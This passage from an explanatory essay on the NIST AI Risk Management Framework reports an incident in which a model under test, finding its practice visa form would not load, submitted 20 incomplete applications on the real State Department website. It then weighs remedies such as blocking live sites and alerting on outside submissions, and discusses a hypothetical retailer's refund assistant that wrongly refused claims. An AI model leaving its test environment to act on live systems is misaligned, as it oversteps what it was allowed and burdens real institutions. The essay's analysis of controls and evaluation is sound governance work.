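A recent incident shows how much the harm can depend on where a model is working. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department in May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live website and submitted it there. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems had not been compromised.

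The model could not have reached the real form without internet access, and the test would probably have ended with an error message. Officials might have wasted time on fictitious travellers if the applications had been complete. If the task had been to practise a bank transfer, the same behaviour could have moved real money.

A CVE record would have been little help, because there was no attacker and the website accepted forms as it was meant to. A better remedy would be to block live government sites during tests and to stop a test when its practice form doesn't load. An alert for any form sent to an outside website could also have revealed the first application in May, in time to prevent those in August.

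Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force, then said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer adds that later that month, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

Manage 4.3 also covers telling affected people about errors. NIST suggests recording how each error was found, whether it has been repaired and how the repair can reach everyone affected. For the retailer, that means reviewing past refusals. If the assistant has been running for six months, it has wrongly refused about 180 claims in Spanish. The new checks won't help those customers unless the retailer reopens their claims and pays them.

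### Whether the framework reduces harm

The AI RMF comes with no evidence that organisations using it have fewer incidents or smaller losses. NIST's *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023) lists nine benefits that users can expect, including clearer decisions about deployment and better sharing of information. All nine concern how an organisation works or what it knows. These benefits may well reduce harm, but an evaluation would be needed to show that they do.

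The retailer's results can't supply the missing evidence, because they are invented and because a sensible manager could have set a $50 limit without the NIST framework.

Comparing incident counts would be misleading. The retailer recorded no wrongful refusals until it started looking for them, and now it estimates 50 a month. Compared with a similar shop that had never looked, it would seem to have become worse by using the framework. Companies that adopt a voluntary framework may also be more careful to begin with, which would bias the comparison in the other direction.

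A fairer study would measure harm the same way everywhere. Suppose 40 shops with refund assistants wanted to adopt the framework, and a trade association chose 20 of them at random to start a year before the rest. After that year, outside testers could send the same honest and hostile emails to all 40 shops and compare the false refunds and wrongful refusals in the two groups. The study should also count the staff time each shop spent, since a shop might have prevented as much harm by spending those hours reading customer complaints.
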